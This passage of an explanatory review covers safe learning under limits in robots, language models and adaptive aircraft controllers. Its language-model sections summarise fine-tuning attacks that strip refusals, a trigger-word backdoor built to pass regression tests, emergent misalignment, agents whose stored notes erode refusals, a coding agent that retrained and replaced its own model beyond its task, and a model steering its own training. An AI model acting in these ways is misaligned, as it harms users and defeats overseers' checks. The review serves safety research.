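The next error exceeds this bound with probability at most δ. The errors can follow any distribution, but they must be exchangeable, meaning every ordering is equally likely. With 99 past errors and δ = 2%, the bound is the 98th smallest error. If that error is 3 cm, the shield might require 6 cm of predicted clearance, because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could each be wrong by 3 cm. With fewer than 49 past errors, the method gives no bound for δ = 2%.

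If the floor suddenly becomes slippery, a bound based on past errors is too small and fails. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which widens the bound when predictions miss too often and narrows it when they are accurate. This is meant to keep the long-run share of misses near 2%. Their theorem limits violations to 2% of steps, provided the shield always finds a safe action. If no sampled action passes, the shield picks the one with the best safety score, which may still be unsafe.

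The experiments compared the method with six established safe-learning algorithms, including CPO and a penalty-based method called PPO-Lag. Those algorithms received the true values of the hidden parameters, while the new method had to infer them. Training used parameter values between 0.3 and 1.7. The test used values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added obstacles.

During training, PPO-Lag tended to earn high rewards but with more violations. In the later test, CPO had few violations but earned lower rewards. The new method combined the shield with a training penalty on risky actions. It had low violation rates and competitive rewards across the tasks, including under the unfamiliar parameter values. The shield and the penalty were each less effective alone. Each episode took 5% to 45% longer to compute than with the basic algorithm. Each method had only three training runs,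 so small differences between methods mean little.

### Mixing a safe policy with a learned one

A layer that abruptly replaces actions can make learning harder. Once it steps in, the outcome no longer depends on what the learner proposed, so the learner gets little information about how to improve. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, instead blend the learner's action with that of a simple safe controller:

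action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action.

The weight λ depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the envelope and 0 at its edge:

λ = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1).

At the edge, λ is 1 and the safe controller has full control. A larger p keeps the safe controller's weight low until closer to the edge. Halfway there, the weight is 38% if p is 1 but less than 1% if p is 10. Blending also scales down the random variation in the learner's actions, so exploration fades out near the edge.

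The system, called AutoSafe, learns p along with the policy, within a fixed range of 1 to 25. Learning can therefore delay the intervention but can't remove it. In one task, a moving cart had to balance a pole at a target position. When the researchers moved the target away from the point the safe controller steers the cart toward, the learned p rose, so AutoSafe relied less on the safe controller where following it would have reduced the reward more.

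The table gives average return (total reward) and average number of violations over five runs. "Hard switch" is a Simplex design with the same safe controller. AdaLam also blends two policies but doesn't explicitly use the weight to enforce safety.

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 479 / 74 | −155 / 24 | 1 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |
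| Price on violations | 475 / 99 | −193 / 24 | 0 / 262,756 | 18 / 17,825 |
| Barrier function | 448 / 44 | −143 / 13 | 132 / 877 | 13 / 17,502 |
| AdaLam | 474 / 40 | −384 / 0 | 89 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |
| Hard switch | 385 / 0 | −124 / 0 | 18 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 478 / 0 | −131 / 0 | 741 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |

The barrier-function results may understate what that method can do. Cao and colleagues found that its optimisation problem often had no solution near the edge of the safe set, and they say more tuning might help.

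AutoSafe's violation-free results on the drone and the four-legged robot also depend on a setting that lets designers make the safe controller take over completely before the margin reaches zero. Those results used a takeover margin of 0.5. Without this reserve, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on both tasks. On the four-legged robot, the reserve reduced the return from 3,485 to 2,015. A hard switch with a threshold of 0.75 also had no violations there and had a return of 1,970, so blending brought almost no benefit over a well-chosen switch. On the drone, however, the best violation-free return was 741 with blending and only 23 with switching.

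Cao and colleagues also tried reducing the safe controller's weight in AdaLam on a fixed schedule, regardless of whether the learner had become safer. The system was safe while the weight was near 1, but violations became frequent as the weight fell, and the data from these violations did little to improve the learner.

All these designs need a competent fallback. *SafeExplorer* (2026) reports simulations in which learners with a recovery controller below a certain quality fell about three times as often as an ordinary learner without one, and earned almost no reward.

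### Three collisions in ten million actions

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazardous areas. A classifier predicts whether each possible action would lead to the robot entering a hazardous area within the next 60 actions. The software checks the classifier against 10 million labelled examples to find out how far to trust it, and deliberately overestimates the risk. It then removes every action whose estimated risk is above a chosen threshold. If no actions remain, the robot slows down or stops.

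With very low thresholds, the robot had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, while PPO-Lag agents with equivalent rewards had between 1,000 and 3,000. Three collisions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but if collisions are independent, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 9 per 10 million, which would still be less than a hundredth of the PPO-Lag rate. The comparison also included PPO-Lag agents with extra training, to account for the data the new method had used.

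The robot had finished learning before this test, which used the same kind of environment as its training. The result is therefore strong evidence that such a layer can make a frozen policy much safer in familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that the collision rate would stay this low if the policy kept changing.

### Violations during learning and after it

Suppose a learner crashes in half of its first 1,000 episodes and never again in the next 99,000. A test after training finds no crashes, and its crash rate averaged over all of training is 0.5%. A second learner that crashes in 0.5% of episodes throughout has the same average. But someone who uses each system for its first 1,000 episodes will see about 500 crashes with the first and 5 with the second.

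Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its safety cost, and the average cost over all of training. The average includes violations that a test of the final policy would miss, but only a record over time shows when they happened.

Kim and colleagues' count of three covers only the finished system. Half of their 10 million examples were unsafe, and collecting the examples for the PPO-Lag version took 400 to 500 million simulated steps. They took a sample every ten steps and labelled it unsafe if a collision followed within 60 steps. One collision could therefore produce at most six unsafe samples, so the collection must have involved more than 800,000 collisions. These collisions do no harm in a simulator, but nobody could gather the same data with a real robot.

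Kwon and colleagues plot training results averaged over the last 20 rounds, which leaves out early learning. Their prediction functions also came from a million steps of data collected by a policy trained without safety limits, and the comparison doesn't include that policy's violations.

Cao and colleagues track violations as they accumulate during training, so a count of zero in their results is more informative about early learning. Averages over several runs can still mislead. For AdaLam on the cart-pole, they report a mean of 39.8 violations over five runs, with a standard deviation of 89.0. This is possible only if one run had 199 violations and the other four had none. Anyone who tried the method once would probably have concluded that it was safe.

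### Learning on real machines

In many hardware demonstrations, the learning takes place in simulation and the robot runs the finished policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on a humanoid robot and a small drone. Safety training doesn't always carry over to the real robot. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026), a policy trained with safety constraints broke limits on a real humanoid about 10 times a second. An outer filter reduced this to 0.8 times a second.

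Gao and colleagues point out that learning on a physical robot uses up time, equipment and energy, and often needs people to supervise or reset the robot. In *CHEQ-ing the Box* (Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe, 2025), a robot arm nevertheless spent eight hours learning to polish a curved, 3D-printed bridge while pressing with a force of 5 newtons and moving at 5 cm per second.

The learner chose the tool's next position and orientation and how stiffly the arm should hold it. As in AutoSafe, the software blended these choices with those of a simple controller, but here the weights depended on uncertainty. Several neural networks estimated how good each action was, and the more they disagreed, the less influence the learner had. Exceeding a limit on position, orientation, speed or force ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

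The first comparison of methods was in simulation. An ordinary learner without limits mastered the task but had more than 6,000 failures, even counting only the first violation in each attempt. With the limits in place, the same learner did not learn the task, because its random exploration kept ending attempts early. The blended learner earned slightly more reward than the unlimited one and had 56 failures.

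On the real arm, the blended learner had five failures in 250,000 steps. It overtook the simple controller after 6,500 steps, or about five and a half minutes of movement at the arm's maximum rate of 20 steps a second. The real-arm test had no unlimited learner for comparison. The learner's weight in the final policy was only about 20%, so the test gives little evidence about what would happen if the learner had most of the control. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

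Early in training on the real arm, the learner's influence changed so quickly that the tool chattered against the surface. These quick changes hadn't mattered in simulation. The researchers fixed the problem by averaging the uncertainty over ten steps, and also gave the learner less influence at the start.

Cao and colleagues also let AutoSafe learn on a physical cart-pole. A small computer on the machine made 50 decisions a second while a workstation periodically sent it updated parameters. They report that in three runs the system operated safely while its performance improved and the weight given to the safe controller fell. They didn't test another method on the same hardware.

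*SLAC* (2025) restricts which movements a robot can try. A simulated robot first learns a repertoire of movements, with penalties for collisions, excessive force and sudden changes. The real robot then learns its task by choosing from this repertoire. The penalties make dangerous movements less likely but don't rule them out.

### What the tester decides

A count of zero violations means only that the system stayed within the limits the researchers set. In the glucose task used by Cao and colleagues, a violation occurs only if blood glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dl. A patient at 20 mg/dl would be in mortal danger, but the test would record no violation. The reward does favour healthier levels, but a separate safety limit is supposed to keep safety from being traded off against other goals in the reward.

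A simulator stores every position, so it can also detect exactly when a robot crosses a line. A real machine relies on sensors, and chattering made the polishing robot's force readings noisier. If a sensor misses a collision, it will be absent from both the learner's data and the test record. Other outcomes require measurements that the robot may not have. Gao and colleagues give the example of a cup-washing robot, which can complete the right movements without establishing that the cup is clean.

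The researchers also choose how conditions change. Kwon and colleagues varied five physical quantities but kept them constant within each episode, so their software had time to measure them. The experiment does not show how the software would handle a patch of ice halfway along the route or a jammed wheel.

Whether retraining helps can depend on how fast the data changes. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tested a monitored retraining system for the US Navy on images of rotated digits. The system could replace its working parameters only if the new ones met performance and safety standards, and designers could also require human approval. Retraining kept accuracy higher on data that the researchers describe as slowly changing, but made no significant difference on quickly changing data. Testing only one of these conditions could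 have made the system look like either a clear success or a failure.

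## Experiments with language models

A simulator can check whether a robot has left its safe zone, but nobody can define a safe zone for everything a language model might write. Training on one subject can also change the model's answers on another. Developers can measure and limit how much training changes the model. Whether this also limits changes in its behaviour mostly has to be tested by experiment, because the certified boxes described earlier cover only small networks or the last layers of larger ones.

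### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a target answer, and training makes that answer more probable, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight.

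Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the original model has a weight matrix W, the adapted one uses

W + s × B × A.

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall matrix with only r columns, and A is a wide one with only r rows, where r is the adapter's rank. If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,192.

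The rank limits the form of the change to W but not its size, because it doesn't limit how large the entries of A and B can grow during training.

### Harmless training and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether these refusals survive fine-tuning on harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on one pass through Alpaca, a common set of instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade how harmful the replies were. The share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. A second harmless dataset, Dolly, had a slightly smaller effect.

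Deliberate attacks needed very little training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. With Llama, ten examples took only five weight updates and raised the rate from 0.3% to 50%, so a cap on updates would have had to be extremely low to prevent this. When models were trained on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, more passes through the data didn't necessarily make them more harmful, but higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did.

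Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Qwen3 and LLaMA-3.2 models on seven datasets and tested them with 520 harmful requests. Every dataset made the replies more harmful than the original models' replies, even a set of 100 school mathematics problems. The size of the effect depended heavily on the data.

Adding safety examples to the training data only partly helps. When Qi and colleagues added 250 harmful requests paired with refusals to the Alpaca dataset, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 such examples it was 22.1%, four times the rate before fine-tuning.

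### Narrow training with broad effects

After training on a narrow task, a model can give harmful answers even to innocent questions, whereas a model that has lost its refusals does harm when someone asks it to. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the example didn't mention. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time. The figure for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, was 4.7%.

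The flaws in the code don't explain emergent misalignment by themselves. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also produced it with reinforcement learning and in models that had never had safety training.

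In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training only one rank-1 adapter, the most restricted form of LoRA, on risky financial advice.

Drake and Eberstadt trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code at different ranks. They asked each trained model eight open-ended questions, sampled 800 answers, and counted those that another language model judged both coherent and misaligned.

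| Training method | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3 |

The tightest limit on the form of the change thus led to the broadest change in behaviour. Full fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did, but caused less misbehaviour. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a specialised way of writing insecure code. They think the easiest alternative is to strengthen a general malicious "persona" that the model already contains, which then shows up in everything the model does.

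This result may not hold in general. Each LoRA figure comes from a single run, and the same series on the 7B and 14B versions of the model showed no peak at rank 1. The low-rank adapters had also learned the coding task less well, so rank was not the only difference. Full fine-tuning is not always safe either. The fully fine-tuned 32B model gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after training on bad medical advice, compared with 25% to 28% for LoRA.

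Drake and Eberstadt also tested a penalty on the distance between the new weights and the old ones. As they strengthened the penalty, the share of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, which shows that a distance limit can stop a model from learning its task. Broad misalignment stayed at about 1% or less, but it had been close to zero without the penalty, so the test can't show whether a distance limit would prevent misalignment.

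Rao and colleagues trained their model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model and protect it from the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. Wang and colleagues report that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in their models. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check whether such a repair lasts and whether it depends on a superficial feature of the examples.

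### Limits on the direction of a change

If the size and rank of a change are poor guides, a limit could instead block changes in the directions that matter for safety. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method of this kind. Let X be the inputs that one layer of the model receives while it processes a set of harmful prompts. An update ΔW to the layer's weights leaves its output on those inputs unchanged if

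ΔW × X = 0.

The software calculates a projection matrix Π once, from the original model and a set of harmful prompts, and replaces every update ΔW with ΔW × Π. This removes the part of the update that would affect the outputs for those prompts. For example, if a layer has two inputs and the harmful prompts activate only the first, training can change only the weights on the second. The method also limits changes in the model's internal activity. It protects only the inputs that the chosen prompts activate, so training could still change the model's response to a harmful request that activates the second input.

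Springer and colleagues argue that such defences give false reassurance. In their theory, safe behaviour depends mostly on a few sensitive directions in parameter space. Training on an unrelated task may begin at right angles to those directions, but the path of training curves. After a short training time t, the weights have moved into the sensitive directions by at least roughly

γt²/2,

where γ measures how strongly the path bends towards them. The loss of safety grows with the square of this movement, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the training time multiplies the early damage by 16, so a test shortly after the start could find almost nothing wrong with a model that is about to fail.

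The theorem describes only the early part of training and assumes that the path bends in this way. Springer and colleagues could not measure the bending in real models because it would have taken too much computation, so they instead measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, the overlap separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception. With LoRA, they found no clear relationship.

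The theorem also concerns training without a projection. If software removes the sensitive part of every update, the weights can't move in the blocked directions, however strongly the path would otherwise bend. But the sensitive directions change as the model learns, as Springer and colleagues also point out. A projection matrix calculated once from the original model would then block the wrong directions.

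Blocking a direction can also increase the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Drake and Eberstadt pushed the model's internal activity away from the malicious persona while they fine-tuned it on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model. Pushes in random directions did not raise the rate. They attribute the increase to training, which they think compensated for the push by moving the weights further towards the persona. With insecure code, however, training that kept away from the persona direction reduced misalignment. A designer would have to know which case applies before choosing the limit.

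### Limits on what the model outputs

The evidence for limits on outputs is better. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets when it learns something new. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings. When models were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their old abilities than those trained by supervised fine-tuning.

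The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%, and measures of internal activity did no better. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The image experiment also shows why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. The network saw a handwritten digit, and any answer that was correctly odd or even counted as right. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the original network gives all even digits together a probability of 0.8, and the digit 0 a probability of 0.05. Reinforcement learning rewards every even answer, so it can succeed by scaling up all the even answers in proportion until no odd ones remain. By the formula given earlier,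 the divergence is then ln(1/0.8), or 0.22. Supervised training on examples that label every even digit "0" leads to a divergence of ln(1/0.05), or 3.0. (The best predictor compares the two models in the opposite order, but this version explained 93% of the variation.)

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one. When they used supervised training with the set of correct labels closest to the starting policy, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on how far the policy moves from its starting point than on the training method.

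A separate check, using the language-model experiments of *Retaining by Doing* (2025), found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation was 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The divergences were estimated from 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker link. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting with tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, but not refusals.

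In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a penalty on KL divergence prevents emergent misalignment. They trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They compared the KL penalty with a penalty on changes in the model's internal activity, and with a method that mixes 5% ordinary assistant conversations into the training data. This method uses conversations that an aligned model predicts much better than deliberately misaligned models do.

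The researchers trained models on arithmetic with the meanings of the operator symbols swapped, to test whether the defences also block harmless learning. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions after each kind of training, and the percentage of correct answers on one version of the arithmetic task.

| Defence | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Swapped arithmetic (correct) |
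|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 25.3 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Penalty on KL divergence | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Penalty on internal activity | 3.6 | 26.8 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 29.4 |
| Selected conversations mixed in | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 36.1 |

The penalty on KL divergence removed about nine-tenths of the misalignment, but it also prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all. Like a fixed ceiling on insulin, the penalty limits necessary changes as well as harmful ones. This was a problem only when the right answers were very different from what the original model would have written. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language rare in training data. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between the defences mean little.

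The method with the best overall results sets no limit on how far the model may move. The added conversations raise the training loss if the model becomes generally malicious, but they don't restrict other changes. By contrast, the protection from a KL penalty may not last once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which a little further training without the penalty was enough for misalignment to spread.

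A KL penalty can also be stronger for some tokens than for others. Rao and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal often begins with words like "I'm sorry", and a model that begins with "Sure, here is" will tend to comply. Designers can therefore penalize changes to the first few tokens heavily and allow larger changes later in the answer, where most of the learning for a new task happens.

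A uniform limit can miss a change in those few tokens. Suppose three tokens in a 200-token answer determine whether the model refuses, and training changes each by a divergence of 2. If nothing else changes, the average divergence over the whole answer is only 6/200, or 0.03. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that a weak uniform penalty failed to preserve the original model's confidence in safety-related tokens. Its method puts a stronger penalty on those tokens and lets the new task largely determine the rest.

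Protecting refusals is a narrower goal than preventing emergent misalignment. An answer to an innocent question normally contains no refusal, so a limit on refusal tokens may not affect a misaligned model's answer to a question about, say, boredom.

### Agents that change while their weights stay frozen

All the limits above apply while training changes a model's weights. An agent with frozen weights can also learn by storing notes, as the banking example of Tablan and colleagues showed. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how such learning affects safety. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, whether through its weights, memory, tools or the way it organises its work.

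A coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from its past tasks. Before it had any notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code. After three rounds of ordinary software repair, with its notes included in the prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

An agent can also learn bad shortcuts from its memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, a medical agent running on Gemini-2.5-Pro had learned that reassurance earned good ratings. When a user reported having been shot, the agent reassured them and suggested deep breathing. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that matched past successes but harmed the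 user or the business. Without the histories, they never chose such an action. The researchers wrote the histories to test for this mistake, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Such a change can be sudden. In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, an agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to offer refunds far too readily. By contrast, safety declined gradually in models that retrained themselves on data they had generated.

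Tools carry a similar risk, because an agent may write one for a harmless job and later use it where it is dangerous. For example, a tool that unpacks archives may use the file paths inside them without checking them, which is harmless until someone supplies an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks like this. On average, eight leading models acted unsafely in the second task 65.5% of the time. Agents also rarely rejected outside software with hidden malicious code. The best of six models rejected 7.3% of the samples, though an instruction to check for safety raised this to 69%.

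Even changing how an agent's work is organised can weaken its refusals. Software that searched for a better way to run a coding agent selected a method that generates three solutions and combines them into one answer. With this method, the agent refused 5.6% of malicious requests, down from 36.3%. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed solution, which for a malicious request was often the most harmful one.

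Simple repairs only partly helped. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test runs a fixed set of cases on every new version of a system and compares the results with those of an approved version. If the new version does worse by more than a set amount, the software blocks its release. Because this limit is on behaviour, it works for changes to memory, prompts and tools as well as weights, provided the test covers all of them together.

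An agent that writes to its memory after every task has no natural release date. Developers can create one by collecting new notes in a separate store and adding them to the live memory only after the tests have passed. In the customer-service simulation, the researchers tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Such a release gate at those points could have blocked the notes from rounds 51 to 60 and kept the earlier memory. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys safeguards including release gates, ways to roll back changes, and rules on how long an agent may keep what it stores.

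A regression test detects only the kinds of failure that its cases cover. Rao and colleagues ran a standard test of harmful requests on their misaligned models and found no strong sign of a problem, because emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to innocent questions. An average score can also hide a failure concentrated in a few categories. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data in 2023, refusals weakened more for malware and fraud than for some other categories of harmful request.

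Someone who knows what the test looks for can also train a model to pass it. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each included three "magic words", along with 100 examples of refusals. On ordinary harmful requests, the model gave the worst kind of answer 4.2% of the time, close to the original model's 1.8%. Adding the magic words to the requests raised the rate to 63.3%.

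As with limits on updates, small permitted losses can add up over many releases unless developers compare every version with the same approved one.

In a staged release, developers give a new version to a small share of users first and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. This can reveal failures too rare for a test to catch. Suppose a fault appears in one out of 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it. If the first stage covers 10,000 conversations, the chance is 63%, though somebody still has to notice the fault.

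The first users bear the risk in a staged release, so it suits faults that people can detect and reverse. It is also less informative about agents that keep learning, because an agent that first goes wrong in its sixtieth round of work will look fine in a trial that ends after thirty.

### Learners that influence their own training

In the limits described so far, people or fixed software decide when the learner trains and on what. In September 2026, the security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that a coding agent, asked only to fix an application's wrong answers, had retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and the agent. A limit built into the official training process would not have applied to this update. The limit also has to control who can read and change the weights, run training software and install a new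 model, and the agent must not hold all of those permissions by default.

A model might also consider how its actions during training will shape later versions of itself. A limit on the size of each update would still hold, but the model could influence which permitted changes occur, especially in reinforcement learning, where it trains on its own answers. Good behaviour during training would also be weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards, because it might have chosen that behaviour for its effect on training.

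## Records of adaptive systems in use

Aircraft were flying with self-adjusting control systems by the late 1950s, so learning within limits has been in use much longer than language models have.

### The X-15

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that reached Mach 6.7 and an altitude of 354,200 feet (108 km). At that height there is almost no air for the tail surfaces to push against, but they quickly become effective again on the way down. The pilot selected the control gains on two of the three X-15s, while the third had an adaptive system, the MH-96, that set its own gains.

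The MH-96 adjusted three gains, for pitch, roll and yaw. Each gain determined how far the tail surfaces moved to correct a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the system found the right value without measuring the air. It raised each gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset size.

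The designers fixed a maximum and minimum value for each gain. They also let the electronic part of the system move the surfaces no more than 15 degrees either way from their trimmed position. The pilot kept a mechanical link to the same surfaces.

The system flew 65 times from December 1961. It often ran well above or below the ideal gain, usually without the pilot noticing. Pilots rated it about the same as the conventional system in most phases of flight and better in very thin air, where its higher gains damped oscillations before the air thickened. But on two flights the aircraft was briefly uncontrollable in roll because pitch corrections were using all the available movement of the tail.

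The last flight, on 15 November 1967, ended in a fatal crash. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, an electric arc in a wingtip experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes, starting a minute after launch. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good. The aircraft gradually turned sideways, spun for about half a minute, and came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

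Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, but the evidence suggests that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of trouble. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise describes a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures that affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft.

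The fixed limits were partly to blame. A gain that was useful in near-vacuum was far too high in denser air, so a gain within its permitted range could still make the aircraft unstable. The system was supposed to lower the gain during the descent, but play in the mechanical controls could delay this, and large commands could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation that the system used to detect an excessive gain. The 15-degree limit didn't help either. NASA concluded that such limits "had no real meaning". Pilots could exceed them through the mechanical link, and the large inputs this required saturated the electronics.

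Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, offer a different explanation, in which the main fault was that the system could not adapt enough. They simulated the aircraft with an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one side of the tail, which they say the electrical disturbance could have caused. The MH-96's three adjustable gains couldn't compensate for this, and the simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and dived. In the same simulation, a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof completed the flight.

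The simulation shows that such a failure would have been enough to cause a crash, but not that one occurred. Dydek and colleagues worked largely from a radio transcript, and their model didn't reproduce the recovery from the spin. In the timeline by Barshi and colleagues, the electrical disturbance ended eight seconds before Adams reported the spin. Dydek and colleagues also claim that a modern controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely, but a simulation of one kind of failure is weak support for that claim.

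*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes Flight 3-65 as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The flight record alone is little evidence that adaptation made the X-15 more dangerous. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them by the adaptive one, and had one fatal accident. If every flight had been equally risky, the chance of that accident happening to the adaptive aircraft would have been 33%. According to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, an adaptive control system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's.

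### NASA's F-15 flights

In 2006, NASA used a modified F-15 fighter to test a learning controller meant to help pilots keep control of a damaged aircraft. Three small neural networks, with 23 weights in total, added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. The software updated the weights 80 times a second, in proportion to the difference between the aircraft's actual and desired responses.

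*Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes two limits on the learning itself. Each weight had a maximum size, and each network ignored errors below a threshold. The second limit, called a dead zone, was meant to stop the networks from constantly adapting to small errors. The engineers flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the thresholds at 120% of the errors they observed.

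Other limits restricted what the networks could do to the aircraft. The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, so the engineers worried most about a fault that suddenly commanded a control surface to its extreme position. Their first safeguard was a monitor that switched the networks off if the aircraft left a fixed envelope of speed, altitude, acceleration and so on. Larson, Burken and colleagues simulated such a fault in pitch, as they report in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. The monitor switched the networks off at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the monitor never reacted, because sideways acceleration stayed just inside its limit.

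To avoid detecting a failure only after it had happened, the engineers limited the learned command directly. Their "floating limiter" places a window around the current command. Inside the window, the command can change at any speed, but the window can only drift slowly, so a command that keeps pushing in one direction soon reaches the edge. The limiter then lets the command change only as fast as the window moves, and stops the networks from learning. If the push continues for a fraction of a second, the aircraft returns to conventional control. With this limiter, the simulated fault in pitch produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

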